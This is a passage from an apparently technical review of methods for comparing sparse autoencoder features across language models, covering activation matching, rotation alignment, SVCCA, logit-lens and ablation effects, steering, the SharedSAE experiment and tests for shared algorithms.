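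Subtraction can remove some of the effect of complexity. For each Pythia feature, Wang and colleagues took its best correlation with a Mamba feature and subtracted its best correlation with a feature in the second Pythia model. If a feature has low correlations only because it is complex, they should be about equally low in both comparisons, so the difference should be near zero. For more than 60 percent of features, the difference was between -0.05 and 0.05. This gives a better estimate of the effect of architecture, but it cannot identify which features with low correlations have a real counterpart.

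Correlation can also overstate how similar simple features are. Two features for the word "in" will correlate highly if both activate on nearly every "in", even if one responds slightly more to places and the other to dates. An average dominated by features like these is weak evidence about whether models share more abstract concepts.

### Why decoder directions need to be aligned

Within one model, comparing features by their decoder directions avoids these problems. It takes a single cosine similarity instead of a million activations, and it doesn't depend on a sample of text. The method isn't reliable between two models, because their neurons need not correspond.

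The cosine similarity between two models' feature directions can't be calculated if their activation vectors differ in length, as in Pythia-70M (512 numbers) and Pythia-160M (768). Even when the lengths are equal, the result can be meaningless. For example, two models might have activation vectors of two numbers each. One represents plural nouns as (1, 0) and past-tense verbs as (0, 1). The other has both directions rotated by 90 degrees, so it represents plural nouns as (0, 1) and past-tense verbs as (−1, 0). The models could behave identically if their weights are rotated to match, yet the cosine similarity between their directions for plural nouns is 0. The second model's direction for plural nouns is instead identical to the first model's direction for past-tense verbs.

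To undo such a rotation, a researcher can run both models on the same text and find the rotation that brings their activations closest together. If each row of $A_1$ and $A_2$ holds one model's centred activation vector at the same position, this means finding

$$R = \arg\min_{O}\, \lVert A_2 O - A_1 \rVert_F$$

where *O* ranges over all rotations and reflections, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared differences. After this step, cosine similarities between the first model's directions and the rotated directions of the second are meaningful. But the step requires running both models on the same text and lining up their tokens, which are the main costs of activation matching.

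McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested how much alignment matters using nine Pythia-70M models trained from different random seeds. An SAE trained on one model reconstructed the activations of the others very badly. From the third layer onward, the mean explained variance was negative, which is worse than always predicting the average (a perfect reconstruction scores 1). Fitting a rotation for each pair of models at each layer raised the mean to between 0.85 and 0.99.

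In a much smaller model trained on sequences of brackets, McCann's SAEs also reconstructed random noise with scores of 0.94 to 0.98, as long as the noise had the same mean and covariance as the real activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a vector well without the right features being active, so good reconstruction does not mean that the models share 85 to 99 percent of their features.

McCann gets more information by comparing individual features, running one SAE on the activations of two models and correlating each feature's activity in one with its activity in the other. Before the rotation, the average correlation in the Pythia models was 0.01 to 0.08, depending on the layer. Afterwards it was 0.25 to 0.44, and 15 to 51 percent of features had a correlation above 0.5. A rotation removes much of the mismatch between seeds, but many features still differ.

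McCann also found that, before any rotation, features in SAEs trained separately on two Pythia models had best cosine similarities averaging 0.91 to 0.93. This is puzzling because, if the models differ by a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match for a typical feature among about 4,000 should have a cosine similarity below 0.2. The SAEs may have started from the same random weights, and training may have changed their decoder directions only a little. The high similarity would then reflect the SAEs' starting point rather than anything the models had learned. Whatever the cause, a high cosine similarity without alignment is poor evidence that two models share features. A forum post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, adds that nobody has yet tested the rotation result in models with ten billion or more parameters.

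### Matching within concept categories

Lan and colleagues tested whether features are arranged in similar ways in different models, for example whether the directions for "king" and "queen" are related in the same way in one model as in another. They paired features by activation, then compared how the decoder directions are arranged in each model, using a measure that stays the same if either model's activations are rotated.

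That measure is singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It starts with two tables of decoder directions, one for each model, in which matching rows belong to paired features. It keeps the main directions of variation in each table and discards the rest as noise. Then it finds a weighted sum of each table's columns so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across the rows, and repeats this for further combinations. The score is the average of these correlations. The tables can have different numbers of columns, so the models can have activation vectors of different lengths, but the score is only meaningful if the rows are in the right order.

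Lan and colleagues first filtered the pairs heavily. They removed features with spaces, line breaks or common punctuation among the tokens in their five strongest examples. A feature active on the "!" in "I am BOB!" may respond to names, while one active on the "!" in "that cat ate!" may respond to food, so a match on "!" could be meaningless. They also required paired features to share at least one top token, and they removed pairings in which several features had the same partner.

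For layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, the token filters reduced 32,768 feature pairs to 8,170, and removing shared partners left 4,796, or about 15 percent. Between 10 and 30 percent of pairs survived in most of the paper's comparisons. The similarity scores therefore describe only the surviving pairs, not the whole dictionaries. For another pair of layers in the same two models, removing shared partners alone raised the score from 0.03 to 0.35.

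Lan and colleagues then sorted the remaining pairs into concept categories. GPT-4 suggested keywords for each category, such as "week" and "dawn" for Time, and they removed ambiguous ones by hand. A feature belonged to a category if one of the keywords appeared among its top tokens. They then shuffled the pairs within each category and computed the score again. In the table, the Pythia results are for the two layers mentioned above, and the Gemma results compare layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B with layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B.

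| Category | Pythia: pairs | Paired by activation | Shuffled | Gemma: pairs | Paired by activation | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 228 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 51 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 36 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
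| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

In the shuffling test, every shuffled pair in the Time category still consists of two features about time, so a label as broad as "time" would count it as a match. But shuffling lowers the score from 0.59 to 0.05. Matching features by category is therefore not enough to find the pairing that reveals the similar arrangement.

But most labels are narrower than "time". Matching features by a label like "the word 'week'" would probably recover many of the right pairs, especially since the filters kept only pairs with a top token in common. Some of the advantage over shuffled pairs may come from features activating on the same word, which a specific label would also capture.

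The categories are also small, and Calendar and Time are not independent because the Calendar keywords are a subset of the Time keywords. With few rows, SVCCA more easily finds combinations that line up by chance, which is probably why the shuffled score for Pythia rises from 0.05 for 228 pairs to 0.15 for 24. The result for Countries in Gemma, with 21 pairs, was not statistically significant. Keywords can also mislead, as "free" was one of the two most common keywords among the 24 Pythia-70M features in the Emotions category but may not refer to an emotion.

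The models looked much less similar under representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between all the features in one model with the distances between their partners in the other. It gave 0.46 for Emotions and only 0.10 for Time in the Pythia models, though even 0.10 was above the shuffled score of about zero. SVCCA can find combinations of directions that agree even when most of the distances do not, so a high SVCCA score does not mean that the two arrangements are nearly the same.

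Lan and colleagues also ran a control with a version of Pythia-70M whose weights were random, except those that turn tokens into vectors. Its features had very low similarity to those of the trained model, which suggests that the method detects something the models learned and not just regularities in the text. Only 1 percent of pairs survived the filters in that comparison, though this is less striking given that only about 2 to 4 percent survived in comparisons of trained models with SAEs of the same kind, which were trained on far less text than the publicly available ones.

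A more direct test of labels would pair features by specific descriptions and compare the scores with those from activation matching. Lan and colleagues tried pairing features by similarity of meaning alone. This worked well in some examples but not in others, perhaps because the pairs were less accurate. For their main results, they relied on activations.

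## Comparing what features do to the output

Two features can be active on the same words and still push their models towards different next words. A feature's addition to the activations is separate from the conditions that switch it on, and later layers may process that addition differently from one model to another.

In the earlier invented example, feature A is active on plural subjects and feature C on sentence subjects, and their activations have a correlation of 0.93. Suppose that A makes "are" more likely and "is" less likely, while C makes both more likely because a verb often follows a subject. The two features would then be an activation match but not a causal match.

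A causal comparison needs a common scale. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7. If $\Delta_i(v)$ is the change that feature *i* makes to the logit of token *v*, the causal similarity of feature *i* in one model and feature *j* in another is the correlation of their changes over the tokens that both vocabularies contain:

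$$r_{ij} = \mathrm{corr}_{v \in V_1 \cap V_2}\big(\Delta_i(v),\, \Delta_j(v)\big)$$

The table gives made-up changes for a vocabulary of five tokens. Feature D is a new feature in the second model, active on words such as "several" and "many".

| Token | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C | Feature D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| are | +2 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| is | −2 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| assay | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
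| spectra | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The changes feature A makes to the output have a correlation of 0 with those of feature B, which has the same label, and with those of feature C, which has similar activations. Their correlation with feature D's changes is 0.87, although feature D is not active on nouns.

Researchers can calculate how a feature changes the output from the model's weights, or measure it by ablation or steering. Calculating it from the weights takes the least compute. Ablation shows what the feature contributes on texts where it is already active, and steering also tests whether the feature can produce an effect on texts where it is not.

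### Calculating the effect from the weights

The last step of a language model multiplies the activation vector by a matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, to get the logits. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the same matrix estimates the feature's direct effect on every token:

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_i = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

Here norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step. This calculation, often called the logit lens, needs no text and takes little time even for a whole dictionary. But it leaves out what the layers between the feature and the output do with it.

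That omission hardly matters in one-layer models, which Bricken and colleagues used for an early comparison in 2023. They matched features by activation between two of these small models, trained from different random seeds. The median activation correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons. They then correlated the paired features' output weights over the vocabulary, and these correlations were often much lower. The two features for Arabic text had an activation correlation of 0.91 but an output-weight correlation of 0.23. Both made tokens in Arabic script more likely, but their small effects on the many other tokens looked like random noise.

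In the most extreme case, the activation correlation was 0.98 but the output-weight correlation was negative. Both features are active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations, and both predict the full stop that follows it. The full stop is the only token with a large weight in either model, and disagreement among the small weights on the other tokens outweighs this agreement. Training does little to constrain the small weights, because other parts of the model already make the other tokens very unlikely after "pone".

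A plain correlation over the vocabulary can therefore understate how similar two features' effects are. Bricken and colleagues instead multiplied a feature's activation at each position by its output weight for the token that actually came next:

$$\text{attribution}_i(t) = f_i(t)\;\ell_i(x_{t+1})$$

Pairs with similar activations usually had similar attributions, and they concluded that activation correlation was a good proxy for both kinds of similarity in their one-layer models. This result follows partly from how attribution is defined, since a feature's attribution is zero wherever the feature is inactive, so two features that are never active together cannot have similar attributions. Still, if the paired features had predicted unrelated tokens, their attributions would have differed even where both were active.

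Output weights can also separate features that a broad label would merge. In a small dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found a feature for "the" in mathematical prose that makes "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem" more likely. A larger dictionary has a feature for "the" in machine learning text that does the same for "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra that does so for "quotient" and "subgroup". The label "the word 'the' in technical text" fits all three features.

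In deeper models, the calculation is informative for only some features. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, looked for features whose ten most strongly raised tokens are similar in spelling and meaning, and whose effects are concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B met both criteria. The exact share depends on cutoffs set at the median of one layer, but the way it varied across layers was stable when they moved the cutoffs. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no features in the first layers met the criteria, while over half in the last layer did.

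They also checked the calculation by ablation. In several layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they took 100 features that had passed, removed each one on the text where it was most active, and measured the change in the logit of the token it was supposed to raise most. They compared this with the change from removing a feature of similar size that was active at the same position but had failed the test. The passing feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer. Median changes ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for passing features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for failing ones.

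A feature without a clear set of tokens may still do something important. Liu and Deng point out that a feature can affect attention in the next layer, changing which earlier words a position draws information from, or how much later positions draw from it. Such a feature might affect the output only through the words that attention picks up, which vary from text to text, so comparing output weights would miss its effect in both models.

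### Input features and output features

The logit lens can also give a clear but wrong result. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a layer 8 feature whose top tokens are all versions of "primary". Strengthening it moderately had no clear effect on the model's text, but strengthening it a lot made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature carries information about the input that later layers use to predict a different word.

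A feature from layer 22 behaved as the logit lens predicts. Its top tokens are versions of "hair", and strengthening it by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Arad and colleagues call the "primary" feature an input feature and the "hair" feature an output feature, and define a score for each role. Both scores start from a list *L* of the feature's top 20 tokens under the logit lens.

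For the input score, they collect up to 100 sentences on which the feature is strongly active and take the most activating token from each. If *T* is the set of these tokens, the score is the share of them that are also in *L*:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and strengthen the feature greatly. They find the token from *L* that then ranks highest among the model's predictions. If its rank is *r*, its probability is *p* and the vocabulary has |*V*| tokens, they compute

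$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}$$

The term in brackets is nearly 1 for any token near the top of the ranking, so the score is roughly the probability that the feature gives its best token. The "primary" feature scores 0.82 for input and almost 0 for output, while the "hair" feature scores 0 for input and 0.81 for output.

Few features have both a high input score and a high output score. In a random sample of 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, and those in the last third had the reverse. Features in between scored low on both. They may perform intermediate computation that neither score detects, since both depend on the logit lens.

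A label match can pair an input feature with an output feature. If one model has an early feature that detects the word "hair" and another has a late feature that produces it, both could have the label "hair".

Knowing a feature's role also helps predict whether it can steer the model. Arad and colleagues tested steering with SAE features on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, using an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average result from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Some of the removed features probably had accurate labels but didn't make the model produce the labelled concept.

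### Why ablation effects depend on the context

Ablation measures a feature's effect through all the later layers. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, used it to test whether one feature has the same effect wherever it is active. They call their method Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). For a context *c*, meaning a prompt and a position in it, they compute

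$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi^{(c)}\big(\hat{\mathbf{x}} - f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j\big) - \phi^{(c)}(\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector, $f_j$ is the feature's activation, and $\phi^{(c)}$ is the rest of the model, which turns the vector into logits. Both terms start from the reconstruction. If the second term used the original activations, the difference would include the SAE's reconstruction error as well as the feature's effect.

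Removing a feature always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction. But later attention and MLP layers combine this change with the rest of the prompt, so the change in the logits can point in a different direction each time. Hoang and colleagues measure how far the directions agree by averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs of the feature's *n* contexts:

$$C_j = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}\cos\big(\Delta_j^{(a)},\Delta_j^{(b)}\big)$$

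If removing the feature changed the logits in the same direction in every context, the average would be 1. A low average can have several causes, so they also test for other regular patterns, such as effects that lie along one line but vary in sign, or effects that combine a few fixed directions.

They applied the method to three kinds of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features. One group of features came from a task about identifying which country a city is in. These features should have fairly stable effects, because the link between Paris and France does not depend on the prompt. But only 25 of the 10,632 features with enough data had effects in a single consistent direction. Between 14 and 36 percent, depending on the kind of SAE, had effects with a simple structure, usually spanning several directions.

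Another group of features came from tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt. In one, a string of random words appears twice, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time. Of 239 features selected across four such tasks (counting a feature once for each task it was selected for), three had a single consistent direction and three more had a simple structure. Such low numbers are to be expected for features that help with copying, since the same feature has to make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in the next.

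These features still mattered to the model's answers. In a task where certain arbitrary words signal a particular answer, removing nine features together reduced accuracy from 100 percent to 18.4 percent on questions the model had answered correctly. Removing nine other features with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6 percent on average.

A cross-model comparison that averages each feature's effects across prompts could miss a real match. Suppose two models each have a copying feature, and a researcher tests both on 100 prompts that require copying 100 different words. In each prompt, removing the feature lowers the logit of the right word by 5 and does nothing else. The average change for each word is only −0.05, which noise could easily hide. Comparing the two features prompt by prompt would show that removing either one lowers the logit of the right word every time.

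Features can also have the same effect on the prompts tested but different effects elsewhere, so a claim that features match causally has to specify the contexts in which the match holds. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about a representation connected with refusal. If changing it makes a model refuse more often, that is evidence about the tested conditions, but it doesn't show that the effect carries over to new ways of tricking the model.

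The FEGA results cover one layer of one model and at most 64 contexts per feature. The effects of many features fit none of the patterns, and Hoang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about those features. Effects might be more consistent in later layers, where fewer steps remain before the output.

### One dictionary for four language models

SharedSAE comes closest to a test of all three kinds of match on the same features. Ognev and colleagues trained one dictionary of 32,768 features on four language models from different developers (Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, so feature 500, for example, has a different decoder direction in each model. Training is supposed to make features with the same number correspond across models, so no separate matching step is needed.

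Training uses positions where all four models have processed the same text, and does the following at each one:

1. Each model's encoder computes how active every feature is.
2. The method rescales each model's activations to the same total size and adds them up across models. The 128 features with the highest sums stay on in all four models, and the rest are set to zero.
3. Half of the time, one randomly chosen model picks the 128 features instead, so that each encoder also learns to work alone.
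4. Each decoder rebuilds its own model's activation vector. It also has to rebuild that vector from each of the other models' feature activations, after an adjustment for scale.

The rescaling in the second step is needed because typical activation vectors differ in length between the models by a factor of about a thousand. In a trial without it, Gemma supplied 93 percent of the total and largely decided which features stayed on. Leaving out a small term that revives unused features, the quantity that training reduces is

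$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\mathrm{err}(\mathbf{x}_m,\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m) + \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m\neq m'}\mathrm{err}(\mathbf{x}_{m'},\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m\to m'})$$

where *N* is the number of models, $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m\to m'}$ is model *m′*'s vector rebuilt from model *m*'s features, and err is the squared distance between two vectors divided by the squared length of the original.

The shared dictionary explained 96.6 percent as much of the activation variance as separate SAEs did. When each model chose its features alone, a shared feature's activations in two models had a median correlation of 0.79. Pairing features from separately trained SAEs by activation gave about 0.44, and even two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model reached only 0.77.

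Ognev and colleagues also had four labels written for each of 90 features, one from the texts that most activated it in each model. For 88 of the features, all four labels named the same concept. The share could be lower for the whole dictionary, because they chose most of the 90 features partly for having similar activations in the four models.

To compare labels with effects, they used FADE to score labels for a sample of 100 features. FADE's first three measures concern when a feature is active, and the fourth, faithfulness, concerns what the feature does to the output. They also computed Arad and colleagues' input and output scores for labelled features. The table shows how strongly each score in one model correlates with the same score in another, averaged over the six pairs of models. The FADE figures are for labels written from all the models' activations together.

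| Score | Average correlation across models |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.93 |
| Responsiveness | 0.92 |
| Purity | 0.92 |
| Faithfulness | 0.37 |
| Input score | 0.52 |
| Output score | 0.48 |

If a label describes a feature's activity well in one model, it nearly always does so in the others. Whether strengthening the feature produces the labelled concept is much harder to predict from one model to the next. Measurement noise could explain some of that gap. Faithfulness scores were low on average and depend on a language model's ratings of generated text, so noise could weaken their correlation across models more than it weakens the correlation for clarity.

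The correlation of 0.48 for output scores is also weaker evidence of a causal match than it may seem, because an output score measures how strongly a feature raises its top tokens, whichever tokens those are. Two features could both score 0.8 while one raises "hair" and the other raises "teeth".

In a more direct test, Ognev and colleagues compared the tokens that 280 features promote. They added each feature's decoder direction to each model at four times its typical strong activation and listed the 30 tokens whose logits rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0 for mismatched features. So the shared features have related effects, but most of the top tokens differ.

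This overlap probably understates the similarity, because it counts only identical strings. For example, a feature for the study of rock layers raised "sedimentary" and "stratigraphic" in Gemma and the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen. Correlating changes over a shared vocabulary has the same problem. Other disagreements were real, such as those between features for word fragments, which raised incoherent sets of tokens in every model.

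Ognev and colleagues then tested twelve labelled features by steering. They had each model continue 16 prompts with a feature strengthened, and language models rated the text for coherence and for whether it contained the labelled concept. At twice the feature's usual strong activation, steering raised the share of texts containing the concept by 30 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. Random features of equal size changed the share by at most 4 points. Features for rock layers and for text in capital letters worked in all four models, and those for religion, war reporting and nutrition worked in three. Features for the names of months and for years in citations did not work in any model, as one would expect from input features.

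Ognev and colleagues conclude that functional alignment is partial. They make a stronger claim about labels, that a description written once can usually be used for all four models.

Both conclusions need some caution because the training itself favors agreement between the models. It makes them switch on the same features much of the time, and it penalizes features whose activations in one model don't help reconstruct another. In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, removing that penalty lowered the correlation of activations from 0.87 to 0.70 and halved the overlap between the positions where features were most active. The high agreement is partly a result of the method and does not show that four separately trained SAEs would have found the same features.

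Ognev and colleagues partly address this by freezing the dictionary and adding models that had not helped shape it. The added models fitted in about as well as the original four. But each added model's encoder and decoder also learned from the features that the original models had selected, so training still pushed the models towards agreement. Training does not directly reward features for having the same effect on the output, so the partial agreement on effects is more informative than the strong agreement on activations.

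### Why discovery scores need not predict effects

Running ablations for every pair of features would take too long, so researchers usually choose candidates with a score that is faster to compute. Often this is a discovery score, which measures how closely a feature's activity on ordinary text is associated with some behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that, in general, such scores do not even determine whether changing the feature would raise or lower the output.

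For example, suppose two features always have equal activations in natural text, and the output rises by one unit for each unit of the second feature but doesn't depend on the first. A regression of the output on the first feature gives a slope of 1, even though changing that feature alone does nothing. Natural text can't show this, because the two features never vary separately in it. The proof extends this to any score computed only from natural activations and outputs, including an activation match, which ignores the outputs.

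Guo and colleagues measured the size of the problem in SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B on eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They compared predictions from a linear probe fitted to natural activations with those from the model's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. When they removed single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91 to 97 percent of cases where removal had any effect, compared with 17 to 35 percent for the probe.

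The probe's figure is below 50 percent partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The probe used only the activations at the last position in the prompt, so it predicted no change for features that were active only at earlier positions. In three of the four models, about a third of the features chosen by one discovery method had a noticeable estimated effect even though the probe predicted almost none.

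Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature that the discovery method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, but they found the same pattern in their larger comparisons. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found, across several tasks and steering methods, that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to select them for steering.

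Gradients could therefore help shortlist candidates for a causal match. One backward pass gives the sensitivity of a chosen output to every feature on a prompt. The predictions were very accurate for small changes, and they still nearly always had the right sign when the change was as large as the feature's highest recorded activation. At five times that size, the real effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half.

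### What can go wrong with an intervention

Steering results depend on strength. The "hair" feature had no visible effect at low strength, produced fluent text about hair at medium strength, and produced only the word "hair" at high strength. A researcher who tested two such features at a single strength might call one inactive when it would have worked at a higher strength. Using the same strength value in both models does not help, because their activations can be on very different scales. Ognev and colleagues expressed strength as a multiple of each feature's typical strong activation and compared several strengths, which is more informative than one success rate.

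Signs are easy to get wrong. If a feature raises "are", removing it lowers "are", so a comparison of ablation in one model with steering in another has to reverse one set of changes. A subtler error comes from ignoring the sign of a decoder direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy model with known concepts, and the model represented some pairs of concepts as opposite directions, **w** and −**w**. A common test ignores the sign of the cosine similarity, so it matches both concepts in a pair to a single SAE feature. But an SAE feature can't have a negative activation, so it is active for only one of them.

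Removing the feature therefore has no effect on the second concept. A researcher can still control that concept by steering in the opposite direction. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 concepts that passed the cosine test had a matched feature that was never active when the concept was present. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of 22 did, but mostly because other features were active instead. Bal also tried the method on GPT-2 small, where 7 of 83 concepts passed the cosine test and one of the 7 had an inactive match. Seven concepts are too few to estimate a rate for real models.

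Ablation can also miss a feature's role when another feature does the same job. Suppose a later layer makes "are" more likely by a fixed amount whenever it receives a plural signal above 1, and two features each supply a signal of 2. Removing either one leaves a signal of 2, so "are" stays just as likely and each feature seems to have no effect. Removing both makes "are" less likely. If a second model has one plural feature in place of the two, ablating single features would suggest that only the second model uses plural information. Feature splitting makes this redundancy plausible, and removing related features together is one way to check for it.

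Strong interventions can also produce activation vectors unlike any that arise from text. Guo and colleagues found that nearly all of a typical steering change lay outside the range of variation they observed in the prompts they tested. They compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and a larger sample would cover more directions, but the concern is reasonable. Text in the SharedSAE experiment lost its fluency at four times a feature's usual strong activation. Two features that both make their models repeat nonsense might look alike without having similar roles in normal use. Comparing each feature with a random direction of the same size can reveal this, as can repeating the test at strengths the feature reaches on ordinary text.

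## When a coarse label is the right level of comparison

Strict tests can reject matches that a researcher has good reason to accept. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, give the example of breadth-first search, which explores linked points by visiting all the neighbours of the starting point, then all of their neighbours, and so on. One programmer might write it with a linked list and another with a queue. Someone who compared the compiled machine code line by line might find little in common, although both programs follow the same procedure.

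Comparing two models also requires choosing a level. McCracken and colleagues point out that universality could mean that models share features, circuits or algorithms, and that researchers rarely say which. They borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Two models can agree at one of these levels and differ at another.

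Coarse labels are especially useful when two dictionaries divide the same pattern differently. If one dictionary has a single feature for words that start with "L" and another splits it into four equal parts, none of the four will match the single feature on a strict activation test, but the label "starts with L" fits all five. If the question is whether both models represent the first letter, matching by label correctly shows that they do, while the activation test misses it.

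A description can be so coarse that it fits almost everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the parts of a model that matter most to a task, using six tasks and five models. When they divided each model into attention heads and whole MLP blocks, a median of 88.6 percent of the parts that one method found important for a single example were also important in at least half of the task's examples. With individual MLP neurons instead, the median was 3.9 percent.

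The larger parts were consistent partly because the same ones mattered for every task. When circuits were made of these parts, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the circuits of other tasks. When circuits were made of neurons, removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another's. Li and Subramani conclude that the larger parts are too coarse to isolate what is specific to a task, and that neurons are too fine to describe the task in general.

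### Benign and pernicious collision

McCann distinguishes "benign" from "pernicious" label collision and leaves telling them apart to later research. When a label repeats because the model carries one concept through several layers, the repetition reflects a real property of the model, not just careless labelling.

Whether it matters that several features share a label depends on the claim being made. McCann suggests reading "the model uses a plural nouns feature to do X" as "the model uses one of the features labelled 'plural nouns' to do X". This weaker statement is enough for the claim that a model distinguishes singular from plural, which stays true if we swap one "plural nouns" feature for another. It may not be enough for the claim that removing a particular feature would make the model write "is" instead of "are", because removing another feature with the same label might not have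 that effect.

Several kinds of evidence would help to sort collisions within one model:

- If removing the feature in the earlier layer switches off the one in the later layer, the two are probably stages of one process.
- If removing either feature alone does little but removing both changes the output, they may be doing the same job.
- If the label correctly predicts what happens when a researcher changes any of the features, the collision is harmless for predicting effects. McCann notes that this can happen with causally related features.
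- If the features are active on different nouns and raise different words, as features A and B do in the invented example, the label has merged things that a causal claim needs to keep apart.

A researcher could compare whole groups of features between models by removing every "plural nouns" feature from each model and checking whether the same predictions get worse. If the groups have similar effects but no two individual features do, the label captures a real similarity that matching features one by one would miss. The researcher would also need to compare each group with a random group of similar size and activity, since removing many features at once can damage a model in ways unrelated to plurals.

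### Testing for a shared algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what the algorithm is. The idea is to compare the difference between the models with the differences that can exist between two versions of one algorithm. They call the resulting score congruity. One round of the test goes as follows:

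1. Take the first model and make a variant of it that keeps its algorithm. One way is to find components that play no part in the task and alter or remove them.
2. Make a variant of the second model in the same way.
3. Run the models on the same inputs and record their activations. Measure the distance between two models by how badly a linear map converts one's activations into the other's, in both directions.
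4. Check whether the first model is at least as close to its own variant as to the second model. If so, add one point.
5. Do the same check for the second model.

After *n* rounds with a total of *s* points, the score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

If the models share an algorithm and the variants cover its possible versions well, each model should be closer to the other model than to its own variant about half the time. Each round then earns one point on average, and congruity is 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, each round earns two points and congruity is 0. For example, 13 points in 10 rounds would give a congruity of 0.7.

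Sun and Toneva tested the method on models whose algorithms they knew. The models' task was to say whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva devised six algorithms, four that sort the list and check the result and two that use counting to detect duplicates. They built a transformer by hand for each algorithm and generated 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights. All 600 models were at least 96 percent accurate, so their answers barely distinguish them.

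Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm and lower between different ones. It also averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, compared with 0.01 between sorting and counting. The 0.43 appears to include each sorting algorithm's comparison with itself, so the similarity between different sorting algorithms may be lower. Still, the coarse description "sorts the list" corresponds to a measurable similarity among these models, even though it covers four algorithms.

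Sun and Toneva then tested trained language models on a name-completion task. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the small and medium GPT-2 models solve this with the same circuit, and Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. For each model, Sun and Toneva made ten variants by altering components outside the known circuit, and compared activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them.

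A label such as "finds the other name" would fit the relevant parts of both families, but it would be misleading about how they solve the problem. Within a family, the high congruity suggests that a researcher could study Pythia-160M and apply the findings to Pythia-2.8B, as the earlier circuit studies also imply. But models in one family also share training text and a tokenizer, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differ. Two pairs from different families were also unusually congruent, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, for reasons that remain unclear.

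The score also has no fixed meaning across tasks. In another experiment, Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token in ordinary text with how it names a word's part of speech. Congruity was 0.48, higher than the average within the sorting group, even though the two tasks are different. They used 0.48 as a baseline and found that closing brackets and full stops scored above it, which makes sense because predicting them depends heavily on grammar.

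### Why equivalence depends on the level

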